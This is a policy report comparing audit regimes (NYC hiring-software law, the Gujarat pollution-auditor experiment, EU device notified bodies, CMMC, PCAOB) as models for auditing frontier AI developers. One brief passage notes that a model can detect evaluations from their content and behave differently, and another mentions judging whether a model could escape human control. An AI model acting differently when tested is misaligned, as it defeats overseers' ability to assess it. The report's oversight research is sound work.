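The city agency that enforces the law accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking of them, staff training, more help from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where needed. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. If it keeps refusing, it will handle complaints better but still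 miss violations that nobody reports.

These details come from Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper also reports that the department accepted most of the recommendations.

In January 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's first initiatives concerned hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools in case of an investigation.

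In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described tighter enforcement of Local Law 144 as something that could follow if the department acted on the Comptroller's recommendations. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. Those could include Local Law 144. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

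The department has shown it can punish companies in the job market. In a case over illegal advance fees, DCWP won $2,266,500 in civil penalties against one employment agency and more than $979,600 for its customers. Those customers knew they had paid a fee, but to bring a similar case under Local Law 144, the department would first have to find out which employers use the software and how much weight they give it.

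## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

Employers in New York City choose and pay the auditors who check their hiring software, and from 2028 the largest AI developers will do the same under the Illinois law. An auditor who depends on a client for money has a reason to be lenient. The best test of a remedy comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment there that changed how auditors got their clients and pay.

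### How auditors came to invent readings

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered yearly outside audits of the most polluting factories, because inspections by the state's Pollution Control Board seemed to be failing. Each factory hired its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the factory and the board.

On paper, the safeguards were stricter than those in Illinois. Every audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to get a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and a factory that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

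None of this stopped factories from shopping around for a good result, so auditors with a reputation for leniency attracted clients. Once a factory and its auditor had agreed on the result, there was little reason to measure anything, and auditors who skipped the measurements could charge less. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000, so an honest auditor would have lost money at the going rate. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and only skimmed them.

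### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
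2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

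Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the factories that still hired their own auditors, who had not been told this might happen.

### False reports and actual pollution

The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. An auditor who wanted to pass a factory without attracting attention would report a figure slightly below that. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

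| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory hired the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor | 39% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the factories reported 93 per cent of particle readings as within the limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were above it. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29 of every 100 readings. Auditors working under the new rules did so in about 5 of every 100, a fall of 80 per cent.

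In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. They reported more pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, though other changes between the two years could have contributed. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could keep the higher pay without doing more careful work, and checks are a weak deterrent if auditors still win clients by being known as lenient. Random assignment would also fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the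 work.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules polluted on average 0.21 standard deviations less than the other factories. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

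The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, too little to rule out chance. The dirtiest factories were the ones that cut their pollution, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases where inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was above ten times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour mainly where a penalty was likely, so an AI regime that has auditors but seldom punishes anyone may achieve little.

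Factories were also no more likely to file an audit under the new rules. In each year, roughly 30 per cent of factories in both groups filed nothing. Some had closed or changed their products, and others said the rules did not apply to them, as many New York employers do.

### From an experiment to state policy

The Pollution Control Board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued the new version in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the experiment. The board's software now assigns auditors at random, so neither factories nor officials can influence the choice. Factories pay the auditors again, but at a fixed price, and academic experts recheck the auditors' work.

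Applying the new rules across the state took about six years from the start of the experiment, even though Gujarat already had certified auditors, legal limits, laboratories and a regulator that imposed penalties. 3ie notes that even industry and the auditors agreed that the old system was not working.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more honest than those whom a factory picks. He or she called the old system a straw man, because some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small public works, such as school buildings. This is a fair correction to Duflo and colleagues, who had written that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor. But the blogger also credited the trial with creating the momentum to overcome resistance inside the board.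 Illinois legislators have chosen an arrangement for AI close to the one the blogger considered obviously bad, in which the audited company picks its auditor.

India's environment ministry has since taken up the idea. National rules notified on 29 August 2025 create a profession of registered environment auditors, and Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that companies are assigned auditors at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could still damage auditors' credibility. In December 2026, India Briefing's *India’s Environment Audit Rules* (2026) advised businesses on how to prepare.

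### Why doubling inspections did little

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment, which tested public inspections instead of private audits. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for some factories and chose the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

The likely reason is that random visits mostly reached factories that were not seriously breaking the pollution limits. If 5 factories in 100 are extreme polluters, 20 random visits will find one of them on average. The board's own inspectors did better because they had some idea which factories polluted most. They visited half the factories less than once a year, but might make ten visits to one they expected to be among the dirtiest. In the researchers' simulations, inspections the board chose reduced pollution about three times more than the same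 number of random ones. The board's information was still poor, and better monitoring would have cut pollution further.

Random selection worked well in the first experiment because factories could not pick a friendly auditor and auditors could not guess which readings someone would check. It is a poor way to choose whom to inspect when officials already have a fair idea who the worst offenders are. New York's consumer department did not know this because it could not see which employers used hiring software, so random checks would at least have given it some information.

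A regulator of frontier AI could visit every developer, but it would still have to choose which models and claims to examine. If it suspected that a company's monitoring was weak, it would do better to start there than to pick a topic at random.

### When testers compete for customers

A public authority could license several auditors and let developers choose among them. New York State does this with car emissions tests, which licensed private garages, petrol stations and dealers carry out. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010.

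The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. Many also sell repairs and servicing, so a satisfied customer is worth far more than the test fee.

Bennett and colleagues found that each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so with one more rival nearby, about 1 in 100 cars that should have failed passed. The first rival had the largest effect, about three times the average.

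The study was observational, and stations in crowded areas might differ in other ways. But the researchers found no such effect at stations that have no customers to lose because they test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and utilities. The effect was also larger for older models, whose results are easier to manipulate. New stations, which had few regular customers, were more likely than established ones to respond to competition by being lenient.

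The study helps explain why the Gujarat researchers did not simply fix the fee. If auditors all charge the same and clients can still choose among them, leniency is one of the few things left to compete on. The study also suggests that two or three licensed AI auditors might be enough for this competition to start. Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to protect, but add that recent American history shows reputation is not enough without oversight.

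### Four ways to assign and pay an AI auditor

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an auditor | Developer | Developer |
| Pool funded by a levy | Public body or lottery | All covered developers |
| Licensed verifiers compete | Developer, from an approved list | Developer |
| Resident public examiners | Government | Taxpayers or a levy |

**The developer hires an auditor.** Illinois and the White House accord use this arrangement, which is the quickest to start because it needs no new institution. The main objection is that Gujarat tried it, with tighter rules on auditors than Illinois has, and the auditors concealed nearly two thirds of the readings above the legal limit. Defenders can reply that an AI audit is far more visible than a textile mill's, and that a firm that wrongly cleared a frontier model would be ruined if the model later caused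 a disaster. That may deter gross dishonesty, but it is less likely to prevent small acts of leniency, since few of them would lead to a disaster traceable to the audit.

Some of the Gujarat reforms could be adopted while still letting developers choose their auditors. For instance, a regulator could pay a second team to repeat part of each audit without warning. But the auditor would still want the developer to hire it again the next year.

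**A levy pays for a common pool of auditors.** Developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would assign the auditors. This design is the closest to the one that worked in Gujarat, where assigned auditors concealed only about a seventh of the readings above the limit. The usual objection is that frontier AI has too few auditors to assign them at random. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, and any of them could measure the wastewater of any factory in the sample. Random assignment in AI might send a specialist in biological weapons to assess a company's network security. A new auditor would also need months to learn how the developer works.

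Both problems have partial solutions. The lottery could run separately for each specialty, and assignments could last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits, where learning a client's books is expensive. A developer could reject an auditor who worked for a rival or lacked adequate security, but it would have to give the public body its reasons, and rejections would have to be limited so that the developer couldn't use them to choose its own auditor.

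**Licensed verifiers compete for clients.** Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would set outcomes, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private firms to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed firm but could choose which one. The firms would design their own rules and tests, and competition should reward those that found cheaper and better methods. Private firms might also hire experts and update their tests faster than a government office can. Several bills in Congress include licensed verifiers, though not necessarily the rest of the proposal.

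The emissions tests show the danger, because those stations had licences too. Supporters answer that the government would judge verifiers by results and could withdraw a licence. Judging by results works when failures are frequent enough to count. A verifier whose clients had twice as many data leaks as everyone else's would stand out within a year or two. But if a lax verifier raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, it would probably still have a spotless record for decades. For catastrophic risks, the government would have to inspect the verifiers' work itself, and it would need many of the experts it had hoped private verifiers would employ instead.

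**Public examiners work inside the company.** They don't need to keep the company as a client. The 2018 study gives another reason to use them, because officials who chose their own targets did better than chance even with poor information. An examiner who works in the building every day should have much better information than a visiting inspector.

Public inspection can also fail. The Gujarat court turned to private auditors because it thought the inspectors had failed, and an examiner may hope for a job at the company being examined. A second team could check the examiners by repeating some of their work unannounced, as the colleges did with the auditors. That would require still more qualified people, who are already hard to find.

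### Small developers and the incumbency objection

Critics of certification, including Jeffrey Depp, say it protects large companies from new competitors. The cost of an audit depends more on the work involved than on the client's size. METR's published work suggested that assessing one developer would take about 84 assessor-weeks a year, which would cost around $650,000 at the Institute for Progress's figure for staff costs. That is 0.13 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 13 per cent for one with $5 million.

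Revenue thresholds avoid this by exempting small companies from the audit, however dangerous their models are. Gujarat's thresholds depended partly on what a factory made and how much wastewater it produced, so a small but dirty plant still needed an audit. With a levy, a government could decide separately who needs an audit and who pays for it. Suppose five developers each have revenue of $20 billion, a sixth has $500 million, and all six need the $650,000 audit. If they contribute in proportion to revenue, the smallest pays less than $20,000. The large companies would object to subsidising a rival, but a model is no less risky to the public because its developer earns less.

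Fixed fees also protect small companies from their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that without fixed fees, an auditor whose client can't switch to another could demand as much as the client would pay to avoid a bad report.

A developer that cannot change its auditor has a stronger claim to an appeal. A second team could repeat the disputed test within a few weeks, and the fund could cover the cost if the developer won. Without a deadline, even a fair appeal could ruin a start-up with one product, while a large company could rely on income from its other products.

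Cheaper audits would only partly answer the incumbency objection. Large developers also have more staff to send to the committees that write audit criteria, and they can book scarce auditors years ahead. A public body that assigns auditors can prevent this advance booking. It can also give new audit firms their first clients, so they don't have to attract them by being lenient, as new emissions stations seem to have done.

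### Where the comparison with pollution fails

The Gujarat reforms relied on measurements that someone else could repeat. The colleges took samples at the same outlet with the same equipment, typically ten days after the auditor, and compared the results with a fixed legal limit. A large gap between their readings and the auditor's, across many samples, was good evidence that the auditor had cheated or done poor work.

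A second team can also recheck parts of an AI audit, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, copied the scores correctly and restricted access to its model weights. Suppose an audit contains 200 such checks and the auditor faked 10. If a second team repeats 40 randomly chosen checks, it has about a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one fake.

A judgement that a model is unlikely to escape human control is different because no later measurement would settle whether it was right. Two honest auditors could read the same evidence and disagree, as METR and Anthropic did over parts of the company's risk report. An accuracy bonus would then reward auditors for agreeing with the second team. They might learn to give the conventional answer, which would be worst when one auditor had noticed something that everyone else had missed.

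Factories knew the date of an audit in advance and could run their filters harder that day. A model that detects when it is being tested poses a similar problem, but unannounced tests are not enough to solve it, because the model may detect a test from its content.

Random assignment and independent pay would remove one reason for an auditor to slant a judgement in the firm's favour, even when nobody can check its accuracy afterwards. Accuracy bonuses should cover only the checks that a second team can repeat. For other judgements, the auditor could publish their reasoning, and a second auditor who disagreed could publish a dissent.

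## How long three older regimes took: medical devices, defence suppliers and company auditors

Gujarat took about six years to spread its reformed audits across the state, with most of the audit system already in place. Three larger regimes started differently. When the EU tightened its rules for medical devices in 2017, it had dozens of experienced notified bodies, but it made them all qualify again. The US Defense Department announced in 2019 that suppliers would need cybersecurity certificates, when nobody could yet issue them. In 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, an old profession in which four firms did most of the auditing.

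### From breast implants to a new law

For several years the French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved. The implants harmed thousands of women around the world. By late 2011 the scandal had brought the EU's device rules under intense scrutiny, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). The evaluation also cites faulty metal hip joints and surgical meshes.

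The notified bodies contributed to the problem because national authorities supervised them unevenly and some bodies examined manufacturers' clinical evidence much more thoroughly than others.

Legislators adopted the Medical Device Regulation in April 2017, more than five years after the scandal broke. It required better clinical evidence from manufacturers and stricter supervision of notified bodies, which had to apply for designation again. Of the 51 bodies designated by October 2025, 45 had already served as notified bodies under the old law.

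### Nearly three years for a designation

Designation was slow despite experience, taking an average of 1,041 days from application to approval, according to the European Commission. The average in December 2021 was lower, at 842 days, because it covered only applicants that had finished within the first few years, and it rose as slower cases were completed. The procedure itself has become faster, and the most recent successful applicant needed 745 days.

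A joint team of Commission and national experts takes part in each designation, but not in the two longest steps. The on-site check that the applicant has corrected its faults takes a median of 245 days, and the national authority's decision, after the joint team has given its opinion on the corrections, takes a median of 197 days. Most of the faults concern the applicant's procedures and resources. A body that had certified devices for years could therefore spend many months proving that it was organised as the new law required.

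The delay was visible early. RAPS's *EC 3 More Notified Bodies to be Designated Soon* (2020) reported that the EU's health commissioner expected 20 designations by the end of March 2020, two months before the Regulation was due to apply. Legislators then postponed the Regulation to May 2021 because of the pandemic, and the postponement also gave the notified bodies another year.

In the table below, the number of notified bodies comes from Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The other figures are running totals for each autumn and come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026).

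| Year | Notified bodies | Applications | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | – | – |
| 2021 | 25 | 3,920 | 502 |
| 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| 2023 | 42 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| 2024 | 50 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| 2025 | 52 | 33,107 | 17,507 |

Team-NB's members alone had issued 180 certificates by the end of 2020, so the regime took less than four years to set up, but certifying everyone has taken far longer.

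### The queue for certificates

Manufacturers could keep selling existing devices on certificates issued under the old law until May 2024 at the latest. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) explains why that deadline could not be met. In January 2023, 21,376 old certificates were still due to expire before the deadline, about 17,000 of them in the first five months of 2024. Notified bodies had issued only 1,990 new certificates and expected to reach about 7,000 by the deadline. Devices whose old certificates expired without a replacement would have had to leave the market, and hospitals might have run short of them.

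The forecast was slightly pessimistic. Notified bodies had issued 6,978 certificates by February 2024 and 8,900 by June. Even so, more than half of the old certificates would have expired without a replacement.

Legislators acted quickly. The Commission proposed an extension on 6 January 2023, and the new regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 20 March. It moved the deadline to December 2027 for higher-risk devices and December 2028 for the rest, but only for manufacturers that had already taken steps towards a new certificate.

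To free up assessors' time, officials also allowed partly remote audits, removed obstacles to hiring qualified staff and postponed the periodic reassessment of the notified bodies themselves. The postponement is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the reform, since weak supervision of notified bodies was one of the reasons for it.

### Assessors who wait for manufacturers

In February 2026, 62 per cent of notified bodies still typically took 13 to 18 months to issue a new certificate for a manufacturer's quality management system. When the manufacturer also needed a certificate for the product, 51 per cent took 13 to 18 months and another 41 per cent took longer. These times start when the two sides sign a contract, usually within two months of the application.

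According to the Commission's evaluation, the notified bodies account for only about half of that time and manufacturers for the other half, often because their paperwork isn't ready. In December 2025, 48 of the 52 bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that manufacturers were asking to submit technical documents late. In February 2026, only 14 said that most of the applications they received were complete.

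A shortage of assessors no longer seems to be the main obstacle. The same survey found 48 bodies willing to take new clients. Notified bodies cite their own lack of resources in only about 6 per cent of refusals. They more often refuse because they aren't designated for that kind of device or because the application is incomplete.

At the end of 2025 the bodies had 13,619 clients for medical devices, about nine tenths of them small or medium-sized companies, and another 1,380 for diagnostic tests. They had the equivalent of 4,897 full-time staff to assess them all, or roughly one assessor for every three clients.

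The number of assessors may have peaked. Team-NB reports that its members' assessment staff fell in 2025 for the first time in over ten years, with 8 per cent fewer employees and 21 per cent fewer contractors. The Austrian survey, which covers all notified bodies but compares only the second half of the year, found 4 per cent more employees and 11 per cent fewer contractors. Applications have levelled off since mid-2025, so the bodies may need fewer contractors.

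Few notified bodies are yet able to certify the most complex types of device, such as powered implants. A body may certify only the types named in its designation, and to add one it has to repeat the whole designation procedure. Nine bodies had asked to do so by late 2025, and three had finished. The AI Act also ties each designation to particular types of system, so the same shortage could arise there.

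### Still unfinished after nine years

The transition is less complete than the certificate totals suggest. Of roughly 18,200 certificates issued by February 2026, only 9,664 were first certificates, and the rest replaced or changed earlier ones. At the end of 2025, 22 of the 52 notified bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their existing clients had moved all the devices they intended to move to the new rules, and none of the 52 said that all their clients had.

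Diagnostic tests, such as those for HIV, come under a parallel law that requires a notified body to assess many of them for the first time. The EU had 4 notified bodies for these tests in 2020 and 19 in 2025. It has extended the deadlines for the tests twice, and the final deadline is now December 2029.

It is hard to tell whether the reform has made patients safer. The Commission's evaluation notes that no major safety crisis has occurred since, but it has little reliable data from before 2017 for comparison. Manufacturers have withdrawn some niche products because certification costs more than the products earn, and companies increasingly launch new devices in the United States first. Fewer than a fifth of respondents to a public consultation thought the new rules had added much to trust in the system. But dissatisfied people are more likely to answer such consultations, so the true share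 may be higher.

The EU is now simplifying the law before it fully applies. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the five-year limit on certificates and have notified bodies carry out periodic, risk-based reviews (Morgan Lewis, *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations*, 2025). The European Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). Parliament planned to vote on it in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

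The dates matter for AI because the same notified bodies will assess AI in medical devices. The AI Act's duties for these products begin in August 2028, between the two extended deadlines for ordinary devices. If designation for AI took 745 days, a body that applied in January 2027 would be designated in January 2029, five months after the duties begin. The EU hopes that its stopgap powers and the reuse of old documents will prevent the shortage Team-NB has warned of.

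### Defence suppliers start from nothing

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, requires companies that supply the US Defense Department to show that they protect sensitive information. Their contracts already required them to protect it. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready*, a podcast from a company that sells compliance services, points out that CMMC only checks whether suppliers have met that requirement. The department therefore had a technical standard from the start, but it lacked assessors.

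In November 2020, a year after announcing the scheme, the department signed a contract with a new accreditation body, now called the Cyber AB. The department paid nothing under the contract, so the body had to find its income elsewhere. A year later the department announced a redesign, CMMC 2.0, which matches the type of assessment to the sensitivity of the information. Some suppliers may assess themselves, but those that hold unclassified information critical to national security need an outside firm to check them against 110 requirements, according to the department's watchdog (DoD OIG, 2025).

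The department began phasing the requirement into contracts on 10 November 2025, about six years after the announcement. Many suppliers expected to need only a self-assessment in the first year, although the department could ask for an outside certificate, according to Summit 7's *November Cyber AB Town Hall Recap* (2025). The second phase was due to start on 10 November 2026. Requirements keep rising until the scheme applies in full, three years after the rollout began.

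Suppliers could get certified before the contracts changed. The figures in this table up to February 2026 come from ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025) and Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*. The March figure comes from Secureframe, which sells compliance software.

| Date | Certified assessors | Suppliers certified so far |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 314 | – |
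| April 2025 | 345 | 89 |
| July 2025 | 455 | 269 |
| February 2026 | – | 932 |
| March 2026 | 759 | – |

The 932 include 36 conditional certificates. Pacific Cyber Compliance's *Pacific CMMC Intelligence* gives a higher figure of 1,042 for the same month, but that appears to include 110 assessments still in progress.

### Enough assessors, or too few?

Pacific Cyber Compliance estimates that 76,000 organisations will need an outside certificate. In March 2026 the 759 certified assessors worked for 103 authorised firms, which issued about 178 certificates that month. At that rate, certifying them all would take about 35 years. To do it in three years, the firms would have to issue roughly 2,100 certificates a month, 12 times as many.

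Yet Secureframe and Summit 7 both argue that there are enough assessors but that suppliers are not ready. Secureframe notes that new certifications fell by 43 per cent in February 2026 while the number of assessors grew by 9 per cent. Assessors issued 1,265 certificates over the period Summit 7 examined, and it calculates that they could have issued about 1,222 more.

Secureframe's comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone who qualifies as an assessor in February is unlikely to finish an assessment that month. Both companies also earn money by helping suppliers prepare. But their claim and the 35-year estimate can both be true. In early 2026 many suppliers had no contract that required a certificate, so assessors could have had free time even though there were far too few of them to meet the eventual demand. If tens of thousands of suppliers wait until a contract requires a certificate,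 the queue will form then, as it did for medical devices.

A national total also hides local shortages. Pacific Cyber Compliance counts only one authorised firm in the whole Asia-Pacific region, in Honolulu. A small supplier on Guam has to pay for assessors to travel there, while a supplier in Virginia does not.

### Checking the new assessors

To start sooner, the department lets an assessment firm begin work before it is fully accredited. The firm must first meet 12 requirements to be authorised. It then has 27 months to meet ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes federal rules. The standard covers impartiality and requires a procedure for complaints and appeals. Staff and board members of the accreditation body must also pass a national security background check.

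A firm can therefore issue certificates for more than two years before anyone confirms that it meets the full standard. The EU, by contrast, doesn't let notified bodies issue certificates until their designation is complete. The American approach is faster, but it depends on a thorough first check, and the department's watchdog found weaknesses in that check. According to *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting Heightening Compliance Risks*, the watchdog made ten recommendations, including a quality control step to confirm that each firm has met all 12 requirements before it is authorised.

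Suppliers choose their own assessment firm, as frontier developers will in Illinois. By July 2025, suppliers had passed 269 of the 277 completed assessments. This high pass rate could mean that assessors are lenient towards clients, or that only well-prepared suppliers had applied before they had to. Nobody has published repeat checks like those in Gujarat that could settle the question.

Suppliers do have one strong reason to avoid a careless assessor. A company that relies on a flawed certificate may face a claim under the False Claims Act that it deceived the government, and the penalties are heavy. The department also doesn't need to catch and fine uncertified suppliers, because it can refuse them contracts. Governments that buy AI could do the same, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

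### Four audit firms first

Accounting scandals at Enron and other companies led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Until then the accounting profession had largely policed itself. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies.

The Board's first chairman, William Webster, was such a controversial choice that Harvey Pitt, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), resigned over the appointment. Webster resigned a few days later. The Board held its first formal public meeting in January 2003 under an acting chairman, Charles Niemeier, who called inspecting the four largest firms a "Herculean task", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Four Top Accounting Watchdog’s List*.

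Niemeier had hoped to complete a full inspection of one of the four firms, PwC, by the end of that year, but the search for a permanent chairman and 100 inspectors caused delays (Accountancy Age's *Delays hit US inspection of Big Four*). Instead, all four firms agreed to limited inspections between June and December 2003, before the Board began its compulsory programme. These inspections gave the Board a baseline for later comparison.

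Registration went better. The Board built an online system in six months, and its members met twice a week for several months to decide on applications. The Board had registered 598 firms by 22 October 2003, when it became illegal for an unregistered American firm to audit a listed company. Foreign firms had until July 2004 to register, according to the PCAOB's *The First 500 Days*.

Full inspections began in 2004, between 17 and 29 months after the Act. PCAOB's *Board Releases Reports on 2003 Limited Inspections of Big Four Accounting Firms* states that firms with more than 100 listed clients must have an inspection every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. Eight firms were in the first group.

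The PCAOB noted that the four largest audit firms audited over 78 per cent of listed companies, and that these companies accounted for nearly 99 per cent of all listed companies' sales. Starting with those four made sense because the Board could cover most of the market long before it had enough inspectors for every firm. A frontier AI regulator would similarly have only five to ten American companies to cover. But the Board was inspecting auditors who had worked to professional standards for decades, while a frontier AI regulator would also have to decide what counts as a good audit.

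The Board was slower to inspect smaller firms. Compliance Week reported that more than 1,400 firms had registered and about 900 were subject to inspection, but that the Board had completed only 99 inspections in 2004, covering the eight largest firms and 91 smaller ones. At that pace, the Board would have needed almost ten years to inspect every smaller firm, while the rules allowed three years.

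### A levy on listed companies

The Board draws up a yearly budget, which the SEC must approve. It collects most of the money from listed companies and investment funds in proportion to their market value, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects. In 2003 about 62 per cent of these companies and funds paid $1,000 or less, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Board estimated its 2003 budget at $36.6 million at its first public meeting. Even that early estimate was more than twice what the American AI testing centre had in 2026, before adjusting for inflation.

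This levy pays only for the inspectors, whereas a levy in the pool modelled on Gujarat would also pay the auditors. Each listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor, so the conflict of interest remains and the Board relies on inspections to limit the damage.

Congress also set the Board up as a private non-profit, so it can pay more than the federal scale allows. Brundage and colleagues want a frontier AI oversight body to have the same freedom. Even with that freedom, the Board started slowly in 2003 and had trouble finding its first 100 inspectors. Despite the levy, it was also still exposed to politics, because the SEC appointed its members.

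### What the first inspections found

The limited inspections soon found that some companies had misread the same 1995 accounting rule and recorded short-term debt as long-term, and that their auditors had missed the error. Accounting Today's *PCAOB discovers Big 4 deficiencies* explains that the error can make a company's finances look healthier than they are and hide a breach of its loan terms. An inspector who sees the work of several audit firms is well placed to find such a mistake, because each firm may assume that its own reading of the rule is the usual one.

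The Board's new chairman, William McDonough, said the findings had not shaken the Board's belief that the four firms were capable of the highest quality work. Outsiders could not fully judge this, because the Board left possible violations out of its published inspection reports and planned to disclose them only if disciplinary proceedings established them.

The debt error is good evidence that inspectors can find what auditors miss, but not that audits improved afterwards. Showing improvement would require comparing the later work of inspected firms with that of similar uninspected firms, as the Gujarat researchers did with factories. That comparison is difficult here because the Board inspected the largest firms first and then every year, which left no similar group without inspections.

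## What sets the time a regime takes

The number of firms a rule covers does not reliably predict how soon anyone checks them. China's filing procedure for generative AI was running within nine months, and more than a thousand services have since gone through it. The EU's AI Office deals with a few dozen developers, but it had not announced a binding assessment of any model 29 months after legislators adopted the AI Act. The table compares nine regimes that bind companies, so it leaves out the US testing centre and the White House accord.

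| Regime | Firms covered | Rule made | First binding assessment | Assessors | Ready at the start | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI | Many, no count | June 2024 | Due from December 2027 | Developers; notified bodies for some systems | Product assessors, but no standards | None, duties postponed |
| EU, general-purpose models | More than 30 | June 2024 | None by late November 2026 | 72 staff in two teams | Neither standard nor profession | None |
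| China, generative AI | Providers of 1,245 services | July 2023 | By April 2024 | Developers, with official review | Filing procedure, experience of filtering content | Warnings, services ordered offline |
| Illinois, frontier audits | A handful | July 2026 | Due from January 2028 | Private auditors | Neither standard nor profession | Audit duty not yet in force |
| New York City, hiring software | Unknown | Late 2021 | July 2023 | 11 auditors found by late 2024 | Federal formula | None known by June 2025 |
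| Gujarat, reformed pollution audits | 473 factories in the trial | 2012 | After January 2015 | 42 audit firms in the trial's first year | Legal limits and auditors | Closure threats, utilities cut off |
| EU, medical devices | 13,619 clients in 2025 | April 2017 | By the end of 2020 | 52 notified bodies | Experienced notified bodies | Can keep devices off the market |
| US defence suppliers | About 76,000 | Announced 2019 | In contracts from November 2025 | 759 people in March 2026 | Standard, but no assessors | Can refuse contracts |
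| US company auditors | About 900 | July 2002 | 2004 | 100 inspectors sought in 2003 | Standards and an old profession | Can discipline audit firms |

Officials set up regimes fastest where they could reuse what they already had. China extended an existing filing procedure, and New York took its formula from federal guidelines on hiring tests. The Defense Department had a technical standard but no assessors, and it needed about six years. The EU already had assessors for medical devices but made them qualify again, which took most of four years.

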